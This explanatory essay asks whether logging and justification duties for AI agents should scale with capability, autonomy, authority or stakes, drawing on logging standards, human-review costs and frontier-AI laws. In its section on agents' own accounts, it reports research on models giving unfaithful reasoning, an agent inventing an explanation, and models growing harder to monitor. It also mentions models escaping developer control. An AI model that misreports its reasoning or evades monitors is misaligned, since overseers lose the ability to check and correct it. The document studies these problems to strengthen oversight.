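# Should accountability requirements for AI agents scale with the agent's capability?

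## AI agents, accountability duties and what can set their level

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. A system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and issues the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to return the item is not. Most agents are built on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which ordinary software connects to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox, a code interpreter or a payment system. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Users often state the goal in everyday language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer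 scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". The EU's AI Act has no legal definition, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes. If weak oversight is part of the definition, a system that asks permission before every step is not an agent, and duties that apply only to agents don't cover it. It is safer to leave oversight out of the definition and treat it as something that varies between agents.

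People will eventually want to know what an AI agent did and why, so rules can require the companies behind agents to keep records and give reasons. It seems natural to require more for advanced agents than for simple ones, though each of these labels combines four different properties.

### Capability, autonomy, authority and stakes

Capability is what an agent can do at full effort and when properly equipped, whether or not anyone allows it to. Autonomy is how far the agent's developer or user has set it up to decide and act without human involvement. Authority is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Stakes, which belong to actions more than to agents, are how much harm an action could do if it goes wrong, who would be harmed, and whether anyone could undo it.

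A bookshop might use an agent to answer customers' email. The agent runs on a mid-range model, it can read the inbox and send replies, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out.

Suppose the shop swaps in a much stronger model and changes nothing else. The agent is more capable, but it can still only read and reply, it still waits for approval, and a wrong reply still does little more than annoy a customer. If the shop instead keeps the old model and drops the approval step, only the agent's autonomy changes. A bad reply is now more likely to reach a customer, but it does no more harm when it gets there. If the shop lets the agent sort old messages into folders, the agent gains authority over a task with very low stakes. If a pharmacy installs the original agent with the same model, permissions and approval step, only the stakes change, because a wrong reply might now tell someone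 to double a dose.

Capability, autonomy and authority can also vary separately in real agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy and almost no authority. Another agent in the essay has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it on a five-level scale. The World Economic Forum (2025) treats both autonomy and authority as design decisions separate from capability. It compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, to a personal assistant that can reach sensitive data on several platforms and act in its user's name.

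Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The risk scale, which is close to what stakes means here, ran from actions with no consequences if they go wrong to actions that could do substantial harm. Routine checks on whether a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The exact scores deserve little weight because they are a model's estimates and Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a single scale from simple to advanced.

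In the same study, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if autonomy depended only on capability. Habit seems to explain part of the growth. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

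In practice the four properties tend to rise together, which is probably why people confuse them. Anthropic found that harder work got less supervision, with some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the least complex tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Giving an agent more authority also raises the stakes when the new permission is a serious one. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried most about failing agents with "write access", the permission to change or delete data, because some of that damage cannot be undone.

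An action has high stakes when it could do a lot of harm, and the stakes are higher still when nobody can repair that harm. An irreversible action can therefore have low stakes, as when a bookshop sends a customer an email that it cannot unsend but that is unlikely to do much harm. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer.

### What accountability asks for

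*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a review of how several fields use the term "accountability", calls the concept "unsettled". One influential account comes from Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, whom the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). They describe a relation in which one party must justify its conduct to a forum, which asks questions and passes judgment. They call the first party "agent A", though it can be a person, a group or a company. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a board. A joint US–EU list of terms, quoted in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), separates two senses of the word. In the systems sense, accountability means that one can trace an action to a particular entity. In the governance sense, it means that a person or organisation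 has an obligation to account for what it does.

Accountability for AI agents mainly means that a person or organisation must be able to reconstruct an agent's actions, explain them and answer for them. An AI agent has no clear legal status and no reputation to protect, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) observes, so a penalty would have no effect on it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* proposes building agents that can give accounts of themselves and demand them from others. Such agents might make the responsible company's job easier, but the company would still be responsible.

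Which company is responsible is a separate question, because one firm often builds the model, another builds the agent and a third, the deployer, puts the agent to use. Regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, while practitioners reply that a deployer can struggle to oversee every agent and decision.

Accountability relies mainly on two kinds of obligation. The first is a logging duty, an obligation to record what an agent did, when, with which tools and on whose instruction, and to keep the record. It supports reconstruction, the first part of accountability. Casper and colleagues set out a similar principle of auditability, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. Their companion principle of traceable identity covers which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. When an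 agent pays a refund, the log would include the customer's request, the order the agent looked up, the call to the payment system, the amount and the time.

A justification duty is an obligation to give reasons to a reviewer, a regulator or the person affected. The reasons may concern a single action, such as why the agent refused one customer's claim and paid another's. They may also concern the decision to let the agent act at all, such as why the retailer thought it sensible to let software pay claims without employee review. Even a complete log may not provide either kind of reason. It can show that the agent refused a claim at 14:02 without showing that the refusal was reasonable, or that anyone had considered whether an agent should be refusing claims.

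Neither duty guarantees that somebody answers for the action. According to NTIA, disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable. The agency's full report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), describes accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documents and disclosures feed audits and other evaluations, which feed lawsuits, regulation and customers' choices. Logs and reasons are inputs in this sense, and they lead to consequences only if a court, regulator or customer can act on them.

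### Two ways to set the level

A rule that is stricter for some agents than for others needs a trigger, the fact about an agent or action that determines which duties apply. The trigger sorts agents or actions into tiers, each with its own duties. A capability trigger is based on what the agent can do, and a stakes trigger is based on what could go wrong with its actions.

NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) reported general support for matching accountability requirements to risk. It is a chapter of the agency's March 2024 report, which covered AI systems as a whole and did not treat agents separately. The report followed a public consultation that drew more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and nearly half of that group was from industry. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" approach, in which every system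 meets some minimum standard and riskier ones carry extra obligations. Applied to agents, that minimum is a baseline duty that every agent carries whatever its tier.

The agency then endorsed tiers of obligations based on both the "risks and capabilities" of AI systems. It described tiering by risk and tiering by capability separately, and the two had partly different backers. Many commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's safety or rights. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, for example, wanted audits to concentrate on uses such as hiring, lending, insurance underwriting and university admissions. Other proposals tied scrutiny to how capable a model or system is, whatever its eventual use. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, proposed certification before release for the most advanced models, and Anthropic suggested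 that developers confidentially tell regulators about large training runs. As an example of capability tiering, the agency cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required developers of certain models more capable than any then released to make disclosures to the government.

Risk usually combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, while stakes cover only how bad it would be. Capability can raise or lower the likelihood, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes but may also be able to do things a weaker one could not. Accountability rules based on risk can therefore depend on capability indirectly, whereas rules based on stakes keep stakes and capability separate.

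Duties triggered by capability and duties triggered by stakes also tend to fall on different parties, because capability depends mostly on the underlying model, while the stakes depend on where someone deploys the agent. Nannini and colleagues note that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be separate companies with separate legal obligations. Their review of EU law leans towards stakes as the trigger. They argue that an agent's regulatory position depends on its field of use, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its internal architecture, which is much the same for most agents.

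The report no longer reflects federal policy. Werner (2024) noted in a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* that the Trump administration has taken a different direction on AI. Separately, the report's chapter on tiers has no rule for a system that ranks high on one measure and low on the other.

### Three agents

Such systems are easy to find. Three invented agents, each of a common commercial type, serve as examples. All three work through a task without asking for approval at each step, so they have the same level of autonomy.

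The first is a refund agent at an online retailer. It runs on a small, cheap model that is much less capable than the best available. It reads a customer's complaint, finds the order, decides whether the claim is valid and can pay out up to 2,000 euros.

The second is a research assistant that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable models in existence. It can only read public web pages and write a summary for the person who asked. It cannot log in anywhere, or post, buy or send anything. Its capability is still high, because capability does not depend on what an agent has permission to do.

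The third is a coding agent, also running on a frontier model. It writes and tests software, and it holds credentials (passwords and digital keys) for a production system, the live version customers use. It can change that system's code and alter or delete its data.

The coding agent would carry the heavier duties under either a capability trigger or a stakes trigger. The research assistant would carry them only under the capability trigger and the refund agent only under the stakes trigger, and each would otherwise have the lighter duties.

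## What logging and justification duties require, cost and reveal

Suppose a customer of the online retailer writes that a laptop arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a refund of 1,400 euros. The refund agent reads the message, finds the order, opens the attached photograph, checks the returns policy and issues the refund through the payment system. The payment system returns a confirmation number, and the agent emails the customer. No employee has seen any of this. If someone later asks why the retailer paid, it has little evidence besides the log.

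### What a log entry holds

A usable log has an entry for each of these steps, with a shared run number so that a reader can put them in order. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of a draft international standard on AI system logging, lists what an entry can include: the time, source, event type, content and severity. That list is general enough for any AI system, but agents need a longer one because they act with permission somebody gave them. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), compliance guidance also calls for the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it used and the result of any policy check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deployed agent partly by its model version, tools and credentials, since a change to any of these can change the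 risk.

For the payment step, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Laptop refund | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | 10:32:07, run 58113, step 5 | The order of events |
| Agent and owner | Refund agent, customer service department | Which department answers for it |
| Model version | Version number and settings file | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
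| Instruction | Link to the customer's message and the retailer's standing instructions | What the agent was trying to do |
| Tool call | Pay 1,400 euros on order 7741 | What it actually did |
| Permission used | Refunds up to 2,000 euros | Whether it stayed within its authority |
| Result | Accepted, with confirmation number | Whether the action took effect |
| Approver | None for this payment; the head of customer service set the limit | Whether a person looked at it |

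Nobody approved this payment, and the last row should show that clearly. If the software fills the field with a manager's name by default, the log will make it look as if the manager reviewed the payment.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* stresses that software should write each log entry when the event happens, rather than reconstruct the log at the end of the run. Otherwise, a run that crashed halfway would leave no log, and a final summary written by the agent would be the agent's own account of events.

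Refused attempts also belong in the log. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for security teams at financial firms in which the software records every blocked action and the rule it would have broken. If the refund agent tried to pay 2,500 euros and the payment system stopped it, the retailer would want to know even though no money moved.

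The same design links an agent's conclusions to their evidence, so a reviewer can trace each claim to its source. In its worked example, an agent examines an email that appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of 184,000 euros. The entry records the agent's conclusion, a confidence score of 0.71, links to the email and a related security alert, the tool calls and the level of human review required. The design is a proposal, with no claim that it has been validated in production.

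A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can edit it undetected. The usual remedy is an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change or delete existing ones. Many designs also link the entries in a chain by including in each one a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. A company could still recompute the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore also stores fingerprints on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check the log without trusting the company.

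These techniques protect existing entries but cannot show that an entry was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026) addresses the problem by routing tool calls through a checkpoint that keeps the log. It aims to have a matching record for every call, even when parts of the system fail, and counts any gap as a defect. It plans to test this but has no results yet. Completeness probably matters more for accountability than tamper-proofing, since an agent with a second, unlogged route to the payment system could leave an intact log that omits the disputed payment.

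Two logging standards were still unfinished in June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard had reached its final-draft stage, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Nannini and colleagues expect the European standard will have to address agents that work through many steps on their own. Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act, so the final wording will shape what many agent logs contain.

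### What is cheap and what is not

Once a company has built a logging system, recording one more action takes almost no time. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured 22.42 microseconds to write a chained entry, against 0.24 for a plain one. That is 93 times slower, but a single step by a model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so the delay adds well under one percent. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured a larger delay of about 2.7 milliseconds per run with a fuller system that also checks permissions. That was 65.9% of the running time in its smallest test, which implies that the test took only about four milliseconds. In a batch of 50 parallel runs, the figure was 4.4%.

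A minimal log also needs little storage. In *Proof of Execution*, a run with eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of logs would take up around 330 megabytes. Checking a log can also require little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The timings and storage figures come from prototypes that their own developers tested on single machines, so a large company could need much more time and storage. But even if the storage estimate were a hundred times too low, a month of logs would take up 33 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

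The 330 megabytes exclude the captured inputs, which create privacy and security risks that grow with use. Every refund adds a customer's message, perhaps a photograph of their kitchen, and sometimes a medical reason for the return. The research assistant's log would show what its user was curious about, and the coding agent's could contain customer data or even passwords. Each addition gives a thief or a nosy employee more to read. Fatouros and colleagues limit the exposure by storing links to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever feasible, although a link is useless once somebody deletes the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents and lets the company disclose single events, so an auditor investigating one refund need not see the others.

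Legal uncertainty pushes companies to keep more data. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among lawyers and a record-keeping specialist, describes financial firms that cannot tell which agent activity counts as a record they must keep. Some retain the material for longer in case a regulator asks for it. This may be sensible for each firm, but it means more personal data is stored for longer.

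Human review is far more burdensome than any of this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. It also warns that agents produce so many log entries that companies struggle to extract anything useful from them. Measured review times are scarce. *Mandato* plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up, but has no results yet.

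If the retailer handled 10,000 claims a day and an employee spent two minutes on each, it would need about 42 full-time reviewers. If each decision also needed written reasons that took a person ten minutes, it would need another 208 people. Checking a random one percent of claims would take one person about three hours and twenty minutes a day. Full review is realistic when there are fewer actions and each is worth more. For example, according to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes a week.

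The case for universal basic logging rests on this difference in burden. A duty to record the time, agent, model version, tool, permission and result would place a similarly small burden on the refund agent, the research assistant and the coding agent. Regulators would not have to classify the agents first. The duty would also protect against mistakes in classification, because nobody can log a past run after discovering that an agent was more dangerous than it seemed.

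There are two reasons to keep that minimum small. According to the draft standard, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down, which matters more to a small firm that has to build a logging system from scratch. If an agent is harmless, keeping full copies of its conversations could also do more harm than the agent itself. Under the draft, risk is the main factor in choosing which events to log, and logging can become more frequent during events such as a cyberattack. This is compatible with a universal minimum if risk determines how much content to keep beyond it. Most of the dispute over scaling is then about who reviews an agent's actions and who must justify them.

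### Three kinds of reasons

Suppose the agent refuses the laptop claim and the customer asks why. The retailer could give three different kinds of answer, and a rule that requires only "an explanation" might accept any of them.

It could pass on the agent's own account. The agent might write that the photograph shows damage typical of a fall at home. This costs almost nothing, and some companies already supply such accounts routinely. According to IMDA, the software company Workday has its agents list the data they considered, the main factors and any uncertainties when they make recommendations in sensitive work, such as screening job candidates.

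It could reconstruct the decision from the log. An employee might discover that the photograph never loaded and that the agent decided without it, which would mean the explanation about a fall was invented. Reconstruction shows what information the agent had and how it used its tools. It cannot fully show how the model weighed the facts, because that happens inside the model. Reconstruction takes staff time, but only for the cases someone chooses to investigate.

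The retailer could also explain why it gave the agent this authority. It might cite the 2,000-euro limit, a quick route to a human appeal, and a trial in which the agent judged claims about as well as employees did. At the consultancy PwC Singapore, according to IMDA, a report-drafting agent has a named "use case owner" who confirms that it serves a legitimate business need and who remains accountable for its responsible use. For banks, Hsu and colleagues propose a more formal written claim about what an agent may do and under which controls, with supporting evidence and a list of changes that would void the claim. The draft logging standard has a narrower requirement that a system's documentation justify the criteria for choosing which events to log.

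A company writes these reasons once and revises them when the model, tools or permissions change, so the work does not grow with the number of claims the agent handles. The reasons will not satisfy the customer with the broken laptop, who wants to know about one decision. But they are probably what a regulator most needs, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly in a job it should never have been given.

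### How far to trust an agent's own account

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models often mentioned the hints they used in fewer than one case in five. The 2026 paper instead tests whether the steps written by 16 frontier models are necessary for the answer and sufficient to produce it. If a model gives the same answer without a step, that step probably contributed little to the answer.

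Faithfulness rates vary a great deal between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 reasoning models, with Claude Sonnet as the judge, and the best scored 89.9% while QwQ-32B scored 56.3%. These scores are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but the models and methods differ, so the gap doesn't show that models have improved. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation, and two 32-billion-parameter models were almost 25 percentage points apart. This is evidence against any simple rule that bigger models give less honest accounts. It is weaker evidence about capability, because a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one.

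OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, offers more direct evidence on whether the problem grows as models improve. They measured how well a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Stronger base models, meaning models before their later rounds of training, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

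Models seem to have quickly become harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning, and presented this as reassuring. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers were saying in September that the company's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

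Monitoring aims to catch an agent doing something wrong, which is not quite the same as explaining why it acted. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, separates checking a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Accountability relies mostly on these investigations. But if a model can solve a hard problem without writing its reasoning down, an investigator who reads the written reasoning may miss the part that mattered. An explanation the agent writes after the event is even weaker evidence, since it cannot have influenced the decision.

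Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It is unclear how well this works on the strongest commercial models, and their developers would have to choose to use it.

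For now, a highly capable agent's account of its actions should probably be trusted less than its fluency suggests. If rules demand more reasons from more capable agents, and companies can meet that demand with text from the agent, the strictest tier may produce the longest explanations from the models whose explanations are becoming least informative. It would be better to treat the agent's account as a lead to check against the log, and to require the reconstruction and the deployer's reasons where the duty is meant to be more than a formality. A weaker agent's account needs checking too. In *Lie to Me*, two of the smallest models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, scored only 56.9% and 60.9%.

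### Reviewers who approve by reflex

Human approval often fails to provide the independent judgment it is meant to add. People tend to trust automated recommendations too readily (automation bias), and they tire of reviewing requests that nearly always turn out to be fine. A reviewer who approves 400 refunds in an hour spends nine seconds on each, barely enough to read the customer's message, but the log still shows 400 human approvals.

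IMDA advises companies to monitor how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, and short response times may point to automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank's claim about its agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval records show that reviewers accept actions reflexively.

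Neither the rejection rate nor the response time means much on its own. A reviewer who rejects one refund in 500 may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have been right the other 499 times. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open without reading it. Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases helps, and a company could mix in a few requests that a careful person ought to reject. Catching those would be much better evidence of attention than an average response time.

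Asking for fewer approvals may help more than urging reviewers to concentrate. IMDA recommends reserving approvals for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent can read files without asking but needs permission to edit them or run commands. For high-risk actions, IMDA says a company can require reviewers to write a justification before they approve or reject the action. This slows reviewers down, at least until they start reusing the same justification every time.

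IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, without pages of raw logs. Tencent's agent explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps reviewers who can't read the commands themselves. But those reviewers are then approving the agent's description of the action, which has all the weaknesses of an agent's own account. IMDA therefore asks for reviewers who know the field well enough to judge the action itself.

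The log therefore needs to record the approver's name, what the approver saw, when the request appeared and when the approver answered. An investigator can then at least tell a considered approval from one given in nine seconds.

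## Rules that scale duties with capability or autonomy

Every agent can keep a basic log with little effort, but fuller records, independent checks and written reasons take people's time, so a regulator has to decide which agents need them. To decide by capability, the regulator chooses a measure of capability, sets a threshold on it, has somebody classify each model or agent, attaches duties to each class, and has the classification redone when something changes.

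For the frontier model behind the coding agent, the regulator might set a threshold for the computing power used in training, at a level only the largest models reach. When the developer works out that its next model will cross the threshold, it would tell the regulator. It would then have to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish the results and report serious incidents. If the developer later trained the model further, or the regulator moved the threshold, somebody would have to classify the model again.

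The main difficulty is deciding how to measure capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a yearly review of its definitions. Reviewers must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capability itself does poorly by these standards. A developer cannot know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, testing it afterwards takes expertise, and outsiders need the developer's cooperation to repeat the tests. For these reasons, lawmakers have mostly used a proxy for capability.

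### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. Developers plan and pay for this computing in advance, so they know approximately how much a training run will use, but the total is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities.

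The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if the European Commission designates it or if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold therefore only creates a presumption, and capability remains the legal test. The Act uses this test because systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble.

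The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, and must supply its compute estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and document and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in 2026, delayed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

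Three US states set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California acted first with SB 53, followed by New York with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose amended version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted the third law in July 2026. All three count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. Under all three laws, a developer of a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and one whose group had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" with many more duties.

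| Law | Developers it covers | What they publish or send to the government | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Notice of the model, technical documentation, incident reports | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A report on each new model; from large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days |
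| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers, renewed at least every two years | 72 hours |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in New York, plus the results of a yearly independent audit of large developers | 72 hours |

Every frontier developer must provide a basic report with its website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also publish a more detailed framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the risks, how they use outside assessors and how they handle the risks of using their own models internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

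Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028. Under the engrossed text (the version one chamber had passed) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must explain any material departure from the rules in its report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The auditor can therefore check the developer's written reasons, a task the California and New York laws leave mostly to the state.

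These laws contain many justification duties but require very little logging. A developer must explain why it thinks a model is safe enough to release, and must keep the unredacted versions of what it publishes for five years. None of the duties in the table requires anyone to record which tool an agent used or on whose instruction.

The state laws also aim at a narrow set of harms. In all three, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. If a coding agent accidentally deleted a shop's customer records, the incident would almost certainly not qualify. So although capability determines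 which developers the laws cover, the duties mainly concern catastrophes.

The size test has little to do with capability or autonomy. New York first defined large developers by compute, then adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork. A company with a frontier model and little revenue still has to report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in both states name only large developers. Those developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

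*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this light approach, arguing that regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules and that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better ones. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management, and much therefore depends on the plans they write. It requires them to disclose these plans and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

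### Tested capability

Leading developers set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do in tests. They began doing this voluntarily, and the three state laws now require large developers to describe such thresholds but don't specify where to set them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels for each of several dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then cover development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September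 2025 version calls for a written case that the risks are acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also tied stricter safeguards to capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that an early version classified systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk. Despite the wording, this is a capability threshold, because it concerns what a model can do without help, not how much freedom people give it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. This is a sensible way to classify a model whose tests are inconclusive, but it relies on the developer to act against its own commercial interest.

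All three companies revise these documents often, so the exact levels go out of date quickly, but the process changes less. A developer names a dangerous ability, decides in advance what test result would be worrying, tests each new model, and adds protections if a model reaches that result. This tracks what regulators care about much more closely than a compute threshold does. A model that is very good at hacking should trigger the hacking threshold even if it took little compute to train, and a huge model that is bad at hacking should not.

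The drawback is that the developer designs the test, runs it and grades it. Under state law, a large developer now faces a fine if it breaks its own framework, but it can reduce that risk by setting vague thresholds, which are hard to violate. The duty to publish a justification for every material change should make it embarrassing to weaken a clear commitment, but it does nothing about a framework that was vague from the start.

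The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a threshold for training compute, and expects the boundary to move with technology and with the tools and permissions that systems have. Including permissions makes the boundary partly a measure of authority. The report also calls for developers to set capability thresholds before deployment for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. A moving boundary avoids regulating last year's frontier, but developers can't be sure whether the rules will apply to their next model.

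### Autonomy

A rule can also depend on how far people are involved in an agent's work. The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* correspond to five roles for the user. Its authors, Feng, McDonald and Zhang, illustrate them with one agent that researches how people in the United States use generative AI, and they keep the model and tools the same throughout. The scale sets no logging duties, but each role leaves different things for a log to show:

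| User's role | How the work is divided | What a log most needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | What the user asked for |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time | Who did which part |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | What the agent asked and what the user answered |
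| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | What the user saw before approving |
| Observer | The user can watch and stop the agent, but nothing more | Everything, since no person took part |

The best argument for using autonomy to trigger duties is that a user who directs every step can later explain what happened, but when nobody was involved, the log is the only record. Autonomy is therefore a good guide to how much an agent should record, even if it is a poor guide to how much harm the agent can do.

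Regulators would need a way to establish an agent's level. The essay proposes "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to an agent's developer. The certificates would tell other developers and other agents how the agent behaves. The essay also suggests measuring autonomy separately from capability, in tests where the agent can work with a user instead of alone. A regulator could then attach duties to each certified level.

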